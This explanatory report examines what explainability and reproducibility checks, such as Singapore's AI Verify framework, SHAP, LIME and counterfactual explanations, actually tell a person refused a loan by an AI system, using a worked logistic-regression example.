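# Explainability and reproducibility of AI decisions: what they tell the people affected

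## What the two goals promise, and to whom

Lenders, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Governments and standards bodies want these systems to have two properties, explainability and reproducibility. Explainability is the ability to say which factors led a system to an output. A result is reproducible if an independent party can get the same result using the same inputs and set-up. Both properties count as grounds for trusting a decision, though a system can easily have one without the other.

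The affected person, meaning the person a system makes a decision about, usually neither runs the system nor sees inside it. The operator, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, has the model, the data and the logs. So the affected person has to work out what to believe from evidence that somebody else produced, sometimes only a letter.

Evidence of this sort is called assurance. It gives someone good grounds to believe a stated claim about a system, so whether evidence provides assurance depends on who receives it and which claim it supports. A bank that has tested its model on thousands of old loans may have excellent grounds for the accuracy figure it quotes. An applicant the bank turned down has not seen the test, and she cares about a different claim, that the bank decided her own case properly.

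### Consistent, correct and explained

Repeatability is narrower than reproducibility and means that the same party gets the same result when it runs the same system again on the same input. Gundersen, writing for the OECD, describes repeatability as doing the same thing again, whereas a reproducibility experiment should resemble the original but still differ from it. A bank tests repeatability when it puts an old application through its model a second time, while an outside laboratory tests reproducibility when it rebuilds the model from the bank's records and then runs the application through it. The laboratory also learns whether the records were good enough to rebuild the model. Robustness means that a system maintains its performance when the inputs or surroundings change, for instance when applications contain typing errors or somebody tries to game the model.

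A decision can be explainable and reproducible and still be wrong. For example, a rule that refuses every applicant gives the same result on every run, any laboratory can reproduce it, typing errors don't affect it, and one sentence explains it completely. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2023), an article about when courts should admit the output of AI, distinguishes validity from reliability. Validity is how accurately a system measures or predicts what it is meant to. Reliability is how consistently it gives accurate results in the same or very similar circumstances. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) warns that people may trust a highly explainable system that lacks validity, even though its outputs remain unreliable.

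An explanation can also be false, which is a separate problem from a wrong decision. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), split explainability into four demands:

- Explanation: the system supplies some evidence or reason for its output.
- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation understand it.
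- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions that its designers planned for, and only when its confidence is high enough.

The first demand is deliberately weak. A system can meet it with an explanation that is wrong, uninformative or unintelligible, because only the next two demands concern the explanation's quality. Those two can conflict, since a short explanation that a lay person can follow may leave out much of what the system did, while a full one may be useful only to specialists.

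An explanation is accurate, or faithful, if it gives the actual reason for the output rather than one that only sounds plausible. Phillips and colleagues stress that explanation accuracy is distinct from decision accuracy. A bank might rightly refuse a risky applicant but give her a made-up reason, or wrongly refuse a safe applicant but tell her the actual reason. The second applicant is much better placed to challenge the refusal, because she knows the bad reason behind it. When the NIST report came out, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

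### AI Verify as a concrete case

AI Verify is a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. IMDA launched it in May 2022 for what it calls traditional AI, which here means models that classify or predict, as a credit score does. The current edition, which extends the framework to generative AI, came out on 29 May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. (The Foundation is a not-for-profit that IMDA set up to develop the tools.)

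The framework has eleven principles. Each principle comes with outcomes to aim for, processes for achieving them and the evidence that would document those processes. A company marks every check as "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and for some principles it also runs technical tests on the model. AI Verify Foundation's 2023 primer, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, states that the framework defines no ethical standards, so there is no pass or fail. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* also states that there is no guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. A completed checklist therefore gives assurance that the company carried out certain steps, but not that the system decides well.

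In the 2023 material, the Foundation grouped explainability with repeatability and reproducibility under one heading about how AI models reach decisions. The aim was for results to be "explainable, accurate and consistent". Accuracy has no principle of its own and is addressed mostly through a check on vendors' claims and a robustness test. The 2025 edition lists the eleven principles without the shared heading, though explainability and reproducibility are still adjacent.

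IMDA defines explainability as the ability to assess the factors behind a system's decision, along with its overall behaviour and implications. One check, for traditional AI only, has the operator run a technical tool that works out how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. The other check also covers generative AI. An operator who picks a less explainable model writes down the reasons, risks and trade-offs, and applies explanation techniques such as counterfactual prompts or word clouds as part of continuing improvement. But the evidence listed for this check is a record of how the operator chose the model, so a company that used a language model to sort applications could produce it without having explained any of its decisions.

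IMDA's reason, stated in the framework, is that it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model (one whose inner workings nobody can usefully read) arrived at a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. Where no explanation is possible, IMDA points operators to other measures, such as accountability and transparent communication. This exception covers most of the systems that an affected person would most want explained.

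The definition of reproducibility requires that a system perform its functions consistently under stated conditions over a period, and that an independent party can produce the same results from similar inputs. "Similar" is loose, since a lender's model ought to give different results for similar applicants who fall on either side of its cutoff. Eight of the twelve reproducibility checks concern versions, logs and the links between them. The operator tracks versions of the code, the training data and the finished model, logs every input and output, and keeps an audit trail of which model was in service when. The evidence for all twelve is internal documentation. Even for the check whose stated outcome is to reproduce consistent outputs, the evidence is the deployment record, which would let somebody rerun an old decision but does not show that anybody has.

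| Edition | Explainability checks | Reproducibility checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sample report, June 2023, traditional AI | 1, plus a technical test | 15 |
| Framework of May 2025, all checks | 2 | 12 |
| Framework of May 2025, those that apply to generative AI | 1 | 10 |

The drop from fifteen checks to twelve is mostly tidying. Two checks on data quality and origin were removed, and continuous monitoring is now listed under robustness. The imbalance between the columns means less than it seems to, since a check is not a standard unit and a company can log versions in many small steps. But it does show where an operator's effort will go, because companies know how to keep records, while nobody has a settled procedure for explaining a neural network. Oddly, the imbalance is reversed in a crosswalk that NIST (2025) published between its guidance on generative AI and AI Verify, where the explainability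 check on model choice appears three times and no reproducibility check appears. That probably reflects the list of risks NIST started from more than any judgement about the value of logs.

Logs are useful to the affected person as well as to engineers. IMDA says it wants them because engineers who can reproduce an error can find its cause. The same record would also show which income figure the bank entered into the model for a particular applicant on a given day.

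Two reproducibility checks have the operator run the model and examine its output. In the check for models from outside vendors, the operator assembles its own test set and compares the model's performance with the vendor's accuracy claim. In the repeatability check, the operator runs the same input several times and sees whether the output falls within "the accepted limits of the AI system owner", so the owner sets the tolerance for its own system.

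The older wording appeared stricter. In 2023 the check required the same output, and for normally distributed data it set the accepted limits at plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences between two tests. About 95% of any normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, however wide it is. If a company takes the standard deviation from its own reruns, a consistent model gets narrow limits, an inconsistent one gets wide limits, and both appear acceptable. The 2025 wording at least makes clear that somebody has to choose the limits. It also suits generative systems, which can word the same answer in many ways, and that may be why IMDA changed the wording.

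The Foundation has also published a sample of the report a company receives after testing, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023). It covers a credit-risk model at a fictitious company and has placeholder text in its comment fields, so it shows only the format. The explainability result is a bar chart of eight inputs, with the loan amount and income at the top, followed by age, gender, race, home ownership, a count of priors and loan interest. Each bar's length shows the absolute size of that input's share across all predictions, calculated with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. An applicant who saw the chart would learn that income mattered a good deal to the model in general, but not whether it had helped or hurt her, because absolute values drop the sign and the chart contains nothing specific to her.

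She might not see it anyway. Under the accompanying advice, the company should consider how far to share the factors with its stakeholders, and can merge them into more generic categories if disclosing them would compromise intellectual property, confidential information or the safety of the system. A category such as "personal details" would hide gender and race, which are both among the eight factors.

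The reproducibility pages of the specimen report show fifteen checks, with five marked "yes", five "no" and five "not applicable". Repeatability and the vendor's accuracy claim are marked "no", and the logging of inputs and outputs is marked "not applicable". The report is still complete, with all three technical tests run successfully, and it advises the company to consider whether it can accept the risk of not being able to reproduce its results.

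### Three parties with different needs

The Foundation's website lists the framework's intended users as owners and developers of AI applications, internal compliance teams, external auditors, and policymakers or standards organisations. The list does not include the people the systems make decisions about. This omission is understandable in a checklist for companies, but it explains much of what the framework contains. Even the text on explainability focuses on the system's direct users, who carry out decisions with its help, such as loan officers in a bank.

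Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to decide who an explanation is for: staff who rely on the system and must pass on meaningful information, the people affected (with particular thought for children and vulnerable groups), or auditors and other external reviewers.

An operator needs to know whether the system works well enough to keep using, and to find the fault when it does not. Averages and version histories are useful for both. If the model errs on one loan in twenty, for example, the bank can estimate what those errors cost. An auditor has to decide whether the operator's claims are true, which requires the records, a way to run the model, and ideally test cases that the operator did not choose. An affected person wants to understand the one decision made about her, in words she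 can follow, but the explanation comes from somebody who has an interest in her accepting that decision.

The auditor's client is usually the operator rather than the applicant, and the framework itself describes auditors as validating their clients' practices. Singapore is now building up this trade. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes an accreditation programme meant to help companies that want to hire outside testers to find weaknesses in their products before release. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA announced the scheme on 14 October 2026, together with a guide to testing AI agents. Competent testers benefit everyone, including the people affected by AI decisions, but a test before release cannot tell an applicant whether the bank later mistyped her income.

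AI Verify has one check, under transparency, that directly concerns the person affected, though it is separate from what the law entitles her to. When an AI system makes or materially influences a decision, the operator tells the people who use the system or are affected by it what factors were behind the decision and whether it was partly or wholly automated. The 2023 version covered only end users. The evidence column still refers to end users, and its example is a shop telling a customer that she sees one product because she bought another. The outcome listed above the check begins with "where possible" and allows for intellectual property, safety and system integrity.

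### One refused loan

An invented case, small enough to work out by hand, makes it easier to see what each kind of evidence can do. A lender uses three facts about an applicant, with money in thousands:

log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 0.04 × income − 0.10 × loan − 0.6 × missed payments

This is a logistic regression, the same type of model as in the Foundation's specimen report. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. If *p* is the probability that an applicant repays, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.50 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.60 gives odds of 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.41. Log-odds of *z* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

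Working in log-odds is useful because they can take any value, so the model can add up contributions without producing a probability above 1 or below 0. However, the same change in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where the applicant starts. Removing one missed payment adds 0.6 to any applicant's log-odds. This raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.65, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to about 0.97.

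The lender approves anyone whose probability of repayment is at least 0.60. The applicant has an income of 40, wants a loan of 15 and has one missed payment on file. Her log-odds are 0.5 + 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0, so her probability of repayment is 0.50 and the lender refuses her. According to the model, half of the people with her score would repay, so the refusal is not a prediction that she will default.

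This case is too easy in one respect, because the lender can see everything in the model and the model gives the same answer on every run. Suppose the lender switched to a system whose probabilities varied between runs, and decided to accept variation of up to 0.05 either way. Our applicant would still get a refusal every time. Someone who scored 0.58 on average would get a loan on some runs and a refusal on others, even though every run was within the lender's accepted limits.

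The applicant has seen neither the formula nor the threshold. She has the refusal, and six questions:

1. Was my data right? If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, her probability should have been about 0.65 and the lender should have approved her. The log of inputs would settle it, and the lender holds the log.
2. What drove the result? The loan took 1.5 off her log-odds and the missed payment 0.6, yet a letter could name either as the reason.
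3. What could I change? She can ask for a smaller loan. She cannot undo a missed payment.
4. Would it come out the same again? With this formula it would, until the lender retrains the model. AI Verify's repeatability check expressly leaves retraining out.
5. Would a reworded case or an equally good model decide otherwise? For generative AI, the framework's robustness check has operators try synonyms and typing errors. Another check has them keep track of the rival models they built and how they arrived at the one in service, so a lender may well have on file a model about as good that would have approved her.
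6. How often is the system right about people like me? An accuracy figure for all applicants covers her only if the model errs on people like her about as often as it does on everyone else.

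## Lists of factors: how they are computed and what they show

The refused applicant wanted to know what drove the result. The usual answer is a feature attribution, a list of how much each input contributed to one output. Anyone with the lender's formula could calculate these contributions by hand, but nobody could do that for a neural network. An operator who uses one therefore runs a second program, which feeds altered inputs to the model and calculates the contributions from the resulting outputs. The two best-known programs, LIME and SHAP, can do this for any model without access to its inner workings.

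### How LIME builds a list

LIME relies on the fact that most curves look almost straight close up. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model that only has to match the complicated one near a single case. For a loan application the steps are:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application, with the income, loan and missed payments changed at random.
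2. Run each copy through the lender's model and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the real application, so that near copies count for most.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a handful of inputs. Its coefficients are the list of factors.

In symbols, LIME searches for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

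Here f is the lender's model, z is an altered copy of the real application x, and z′ is that copy in terms a person can read. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. L is the simple model's total weighted error. Ω is a penalty for complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the length of the list.

If the lender ran LIME on the log-odds and kept all three inputs, LIME would return the coefficients of the lender's formula (0.04, −0.10 and −0.6), because the log-odds are a straight-line function of the inputs. A neural network's output may bend sharply even close to the applicant's case, and then no straight line describes it accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies.

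Lists like these can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of posts not used in training. LIME's lists showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

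### How SHAP builds a list

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time. It attributes each resulting change in the model's output to the input it has just swapped. The size of the change can depend on which inputs SHAP swapped earlier, so it averages the changes over every possible order.

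Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45, asks for a loan of 11 and has 0.5 missed payments. The lender's formula gives this applicant log-odds of 0.9, or a probability of about 0.71. Our applicant's probability is 0.50, so there is a difference of about 21 percentage points to divide among the three factors. We replace the average figures with hers one at a time. Her loan lowers the probability by 8.8 points if we replace it first and by 9.9 if we replace it last, because the probability curve is steeper closer to 0.50. Averaged over all six possible orders, the loan accounts for 9.4 points, the missed payment for 7.0 and income for 4.7, which add up to the full difference.

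The general formula for the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, go in before i. With three inputs, the loan goes in first in two of the six orders, so the empty group gets a weight of one third.

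For a linear model, the order makes no difference and the formula simplifies to coefficient × (value − baseline). The lender's model is linear in log-odds, so log-odds are the easier scale to use from here on.

The best argument for SHAP is a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee set three requirements: the shares and the baseline output must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Once someone has chosen how to represent absent inputs, only the Shapley shares meet all three requirements, but the proof provides no basis for that choice.

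An exact calculation can also take a lot of computing, because it needs an output for every possible group of inputs. The loan has 8 groups, but a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. A common version called KernelSHAP therefore samples the groups, so its shares vary a little from run to run. LIME's results also vary between runs because its copies are random.

### The choice of baseline

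An average applicant is only one possible comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, also lists a baseline of all zeros and a sample of cases from the training data among the common choices. A lender might instead compare the applicant with the people it approved, who in this example have an average income of 60, an average loan of 10 and no missed payments. The table gives her shares in log-odds.

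| Baseline (income, loan, missed payments) | Income | Loan | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (45, 11, 0.5) | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average approved applicant (60, 10, 0) | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | +1.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The size of the loan is the main reason for the refusal when she is compared with the average applicant. When she is compared with the average approved applicant, the main reason is her income, and the size of the loan ranks last. Both lists are correct, and each adds up exactly to the gap between her log-odds and those of the baseline. The first explains why she scored lower than applicants in general, and the second why she scored lower than the people who got loans. Her income counts in her favour if the baseline is all zeros, but someone who earns nothing and wants to borrow nothing is not a realistic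 comparison.

The applicant may ask for a smaller loan if the letter gives the size of the loan as the main reason, but she may decide there is no point in applying again if it gives her income. The lender chooses the baseline her application is compared with, and could choose whichever one puts the least awkward reason first. If the letter doesn't state the baseline, she lacks information she needs to interpret the reasons.

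The baseline gets more complicated when inputs are related. Suppose that people with missed payments also tend to have low incomes. To work out what the missed payment contributes before her income is added, SHAP can fill in incomes from all applicants or only from those who have also missed a payment. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the inputs are independent. Using only applicants who have missed a payment keeps the combinations realistic, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this method can give a large share to an input the model ignores. Filling in from all applicants is better for an applicant who wants to know what the model used.

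### Different methods, different lists

Two lists for the same decision can differ because of the baseline or the choice of method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

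Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying six attribution methods to models they had trained on several datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 US defendants whom a tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes had a negative rank correlation, which means that one method tended to rank higher the factors that the other ranked lower. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because it had 20 inputs and the COMPAS data only 7. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

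Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods measure different things. A few of the six report slopes, meaning how fast the output changes as an input changes. Others multiply a slope by the input's value or by its distance from a baseline. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods agreed closely within each of these groups but not across them. In the loan formula, ranking by slope puts the missed payment first, at 0.6 per payment against 0.10 per thousand borrowed, whereas SHAP puts the loan first if the baseline is the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting lists is correct, because each method has its own assumptions built in. This is reasonable as mathematics, but the applicant will get only one list, without being told the assumptions behind it.

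The people who choose the method have little guidance either. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants who were offered KernelSHAP chose it about two thirds of the time. Participants' reasons for their choices included a method's theory, how recently it came out, and whether an explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of those, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two would try to measure how faithful each explanation was. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest a settled professional standard.

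*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something a developer can control while training the model. Reducing it might well produce models that are easier to explain. But if the developer trained the model to make two methods agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Newer tests have examined how stable and faithful the lists are. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band without changing the model. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of the 120 people studied. For between 45% and 94%, the class stayed the same but the share that SHAP gave to age changed a lot. The order of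 the factors hardly changed. Across repeated runs, LIME's shares varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, and in four of the six main comparisons the age bands affected LIME no more than this run-to-run variation did. The study covers only one model and one altered input, and the banding changed what the model received as well as what the methods explained. Still, it suggests that applicants can trust the order of a list more than any percentages attached to it.

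Even the order of the factors may change when a model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Training can produce equally good models that rely mainly on one or mainly on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between them. The paper reports this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proposes averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties where two inputs are interchangeable. However, its rankings concern a model's overall behaviour, and an average over 25 models poorly describes the one model that refused a particular person. The work is also a preprint by independent researchers, so the 68% figure needs confirmation.

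A lender can't use its model's accuracy to prove that its lists of factors are good. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 32 datasets to test LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that removes one input at a time. It compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Better predictions did not always come with better explanations, and the quality of the explanations seemed to depend more on the complexity of the data.

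All of this holds only if the operator is honest. Patel reviews work showing that a dishonest operator can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP lists look harmless.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People naturally read a list of factors as a guide to how the model behaves. If the list shows that income counted against an applicant, she will assume that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for many models SHAP does not support this inference.

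Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. The shares that a complete method assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A linear method treats each input separately whenever the model does. Two widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties.

Even when a model has only one input, a list of factors may not show whether a small change would help the applicant. Suppose the input is income, the applicant's income is 40, the baseline is 45, and the score is 0.2 higher at 45 than at 40. If the score climbs steadily from 40 to 45, a small raise helps her. If it dips until 42 and then climbs steeply, the same raise hurts her. Her list is the same in both cases, because completeness fixes income's share at −0.2 whatever the score does between 40 and 45.

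The theorem generalises this. Suppose somebody has to judge from the list alone whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Let the specificity be the chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and the sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each for the worst case among the possible models. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falling" gives 0 and 1. No way of reading the list can guarantee a better result than these. The proof works because, for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model with that share and that behaviour.

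The result depends on several conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range she is asking about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to bend freely away from her case. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are, but logistic regression is not.
- The person reading the list knows nothing further about the model or how the developer trained it.

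So the theorem doesn't apply to the loan formula. Anyone who knows her income, the baseline and the share of −0.2 can divide −0.2 by −5, the difference between her income and the baseline, and recover the coefficient of 0.04. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME either, and it doesn't rule out that real neural networks behave better than the worst imaginable ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approvals, with ten neural networks for each. They checked whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images, and nobody could tell beforehand when they would.

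SHAP may have done poorly on the question of direction partly because of how the shares were interpreted in the experiment, where a larger positive share was taken as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. That interpretation is wrong even for the loan formula, where income has a negative share because the applicant earns less than the baseline, but more income would still help her. The experiment followed published practice, though, and an applicant without the baseline would probably make the same mistake. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the list.

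Later papers have sometimes misreported the theorem. Caraker and colleagues say it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a narrower result, which is more useful to an affected person because it identifies a question she should not try to answer from a SHAP list.

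As an alternative, they propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, the lender can change the income, run the model again and compare the results. For a model with ten inputs and a limit on how abruptly its output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response to a small change more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. A lender can easily do this, but an applicant without access to the model can't. Counterfactual explanations report the result of this kind of search.

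### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Krishna and colleagues cite her article for the point that an explanation produced afterwards can be so unfaithful to the model that it is mostly useless. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Our applicant would learn more from the lender's one-line formula than from any of the three lists in the table, because she could enter her own figures and choose her own comparison.

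An obvious objection to using simpler models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee state that complex models often do best on large modern datasets. Krishna and colleagues trained both simple and complex models while studying explanations, and the shares of test cases that the models classified correctly give some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model on small tables of data.

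| Model | Defendants' risk group | German loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The readable model ties for the highest accuracy on the defendants and comes within one percentage point of the best model on the loans. The loan test had only 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people and none of these gaps means much. The figures also don't show how much accuracy a large bank with millions of records would lose by using only simple models. They do suggest that a lender with a short application form should have to show that a black box is more accurate, rather than assume it.

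AI Verify Foundation's specimen report similarly warns of a possible loss of trust if a company shows no preference for the more explainable of two models that perform about equally well. The company in the report uses a logistic regression, so it could have published the coefficients, with their plus and minus signs, instead of the unsigned SHAP chart.

Even a linear formula can be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds of inputs contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. A readable formula also doesn't help an applicant if the lender keeps it secret.

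### What the applicant can conclude from her list

Suppose the lender tells her that the loan counted for −0.4, the missed payment for −0.3 and her income for −0.2, compared with the average applicant. If the calculation is faithful, she knows which recorded inputs lowered her score relative to that baseline, and by how much. The missed payment may be the most useful entry, because if she has never missed one, she learns that her file contains a mistake.

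The list shows the same −0.3 whether the missed payment is hers or a stranger's, because SHAP works from the record. Nor does it show whether one missed payment should lower the log-odds by 0.6. The lender may have estimated that weight from old loans that it handled badly, and a faithful list would reproduce the bad weight without flagging it. A factor that looks strange to her is a reason to ask questions, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that it shows only that the model is wrong about some case near hers, not necessarily about her own.

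## Explanations that say what would have to change

A list of factors doesn't tell our applicant what would have got her the loan. The lender could tell her that it would have approved a loan of 10.9 instead of 15, or the full 15 if she had earned 50.2 instead of 40. Such statements are called counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that operators give them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, because they can do so without having to explain how their models work inside.

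A counterfactual explanation gives the input values that led to a decision and other values that would have led to a different one if the remaining inputs had stayed the same. Usually many sets of values would do. The ideal set is the one that differs least from the real application and still gets the other decision.

### Finding the closest approved application

Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the application, looking for the altered version x′ that minimises

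λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the altered application and the real one, x. The program raises λ in steps, which increases the penalty for missing y′, until the output is close enough to y′. Such a search can stop at an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as additional counterfactuals.

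The lender's formula is simple enough to solve by hand. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of about 0.405, and the applicant's log-odds are 0. Each thousand off the loan adds 0.10, so she could reach 0.60 by borrowing about 4.1 thousand less. Each thousand of extra income adds 0.04, so she could instead reach it by earning about 10.2 thousand more.

Which of these is closer depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues suggest

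d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical applicant is from the median on input k. A change of 5 in something that varies a lot between applicants therefore counts as smaller than a change of 5 in something that hardly varies. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs, which are easier to follow. The table shows the closest approved application under three measures. It leaves the missed payment alone, since she cannot undo it, and the deviations in the last row are invented.

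| Distance measure | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, in thousands | 40 | 10.9 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 41.4 | 11.5 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its MAD (10 for income, 3 for the loan) | 50.2 | 15 |

Some ways of measuring the size of a change give absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When they measured changes by their plain squares, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale, an exam score of 28.9, and being white. With the measure they recommend, the grade average stayed at 3.3, and the answer was an exam score of 33.5 and being white. No student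 can act on the condition of being white, but it shows that the model used race.

### What the applicant learns, and who chooses it

All three answers in the table are true, and so are countless others that combine a slightly smaller loan with a slightly higher income. The lender chooses which one goes in the letter, as it chose the baseline for her list of factors, and its choice can again encourage her to reapply or put her off. Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that operators could use their advice to steer people towards whatever suits the institution, which gives an applicant good reason to ask for more than one counterfactual.

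A counterfactual also shows her how far she was from approval, which a factor list does not. Her list of −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 compares her with the average applicant, and it would be the same whether the lender's threshold were 0.51 or 0.90. Learning that a loan of 10.9 would have been approved shows her that she asked for about 4 too much. With both counterfactuals, she can also work out which combinations of a smaller loan and a higher income would have been enough. Borrowing 4.1 less has the same effect as earning 10.2 more, so each extra thousand of income makes up for about 400 of borrowing.

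This calculation relies on the formula being linear. A neural network might approve both of those applications and refuse one halfway between them, or even refuse a loan smaller than 10.9. With either kind of model, she still doesn't learn that her probability was 0.50 or that the lender required 0.60.

### Advice that stops working

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different decision in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) contrasts it with contesting, which aims to change a past decision. The paper cites Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument that recourse matters because people can plan their lives only if institutions are reasonably predictable. On that view, advice is harmful if it stops working before anyone can finish following it.

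Suppose our applicant saves for a year so that she needs to borrow only 10.9, and meanwhile the lender raises its threshold from 0.60 to 0.65. Her probability is now 0.601, as the lender said it would be, but the lender refuses her again. To pass the new threshold, she would have to borrow no more than 8.8. Even under the old threshold, she would be refused if her income were 39 instead of 40, because her probability would be 0.59.

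The closest approved application is fragile because it lies only just on the right side of the boundary. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, prove that cheaper advice is on average more likely to fail, provided that the boundary moves at random with no tendency in either direction. For a linear model, they also derive the share of advice that fails when the boundary moves a distance δ against the applicants:

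share that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

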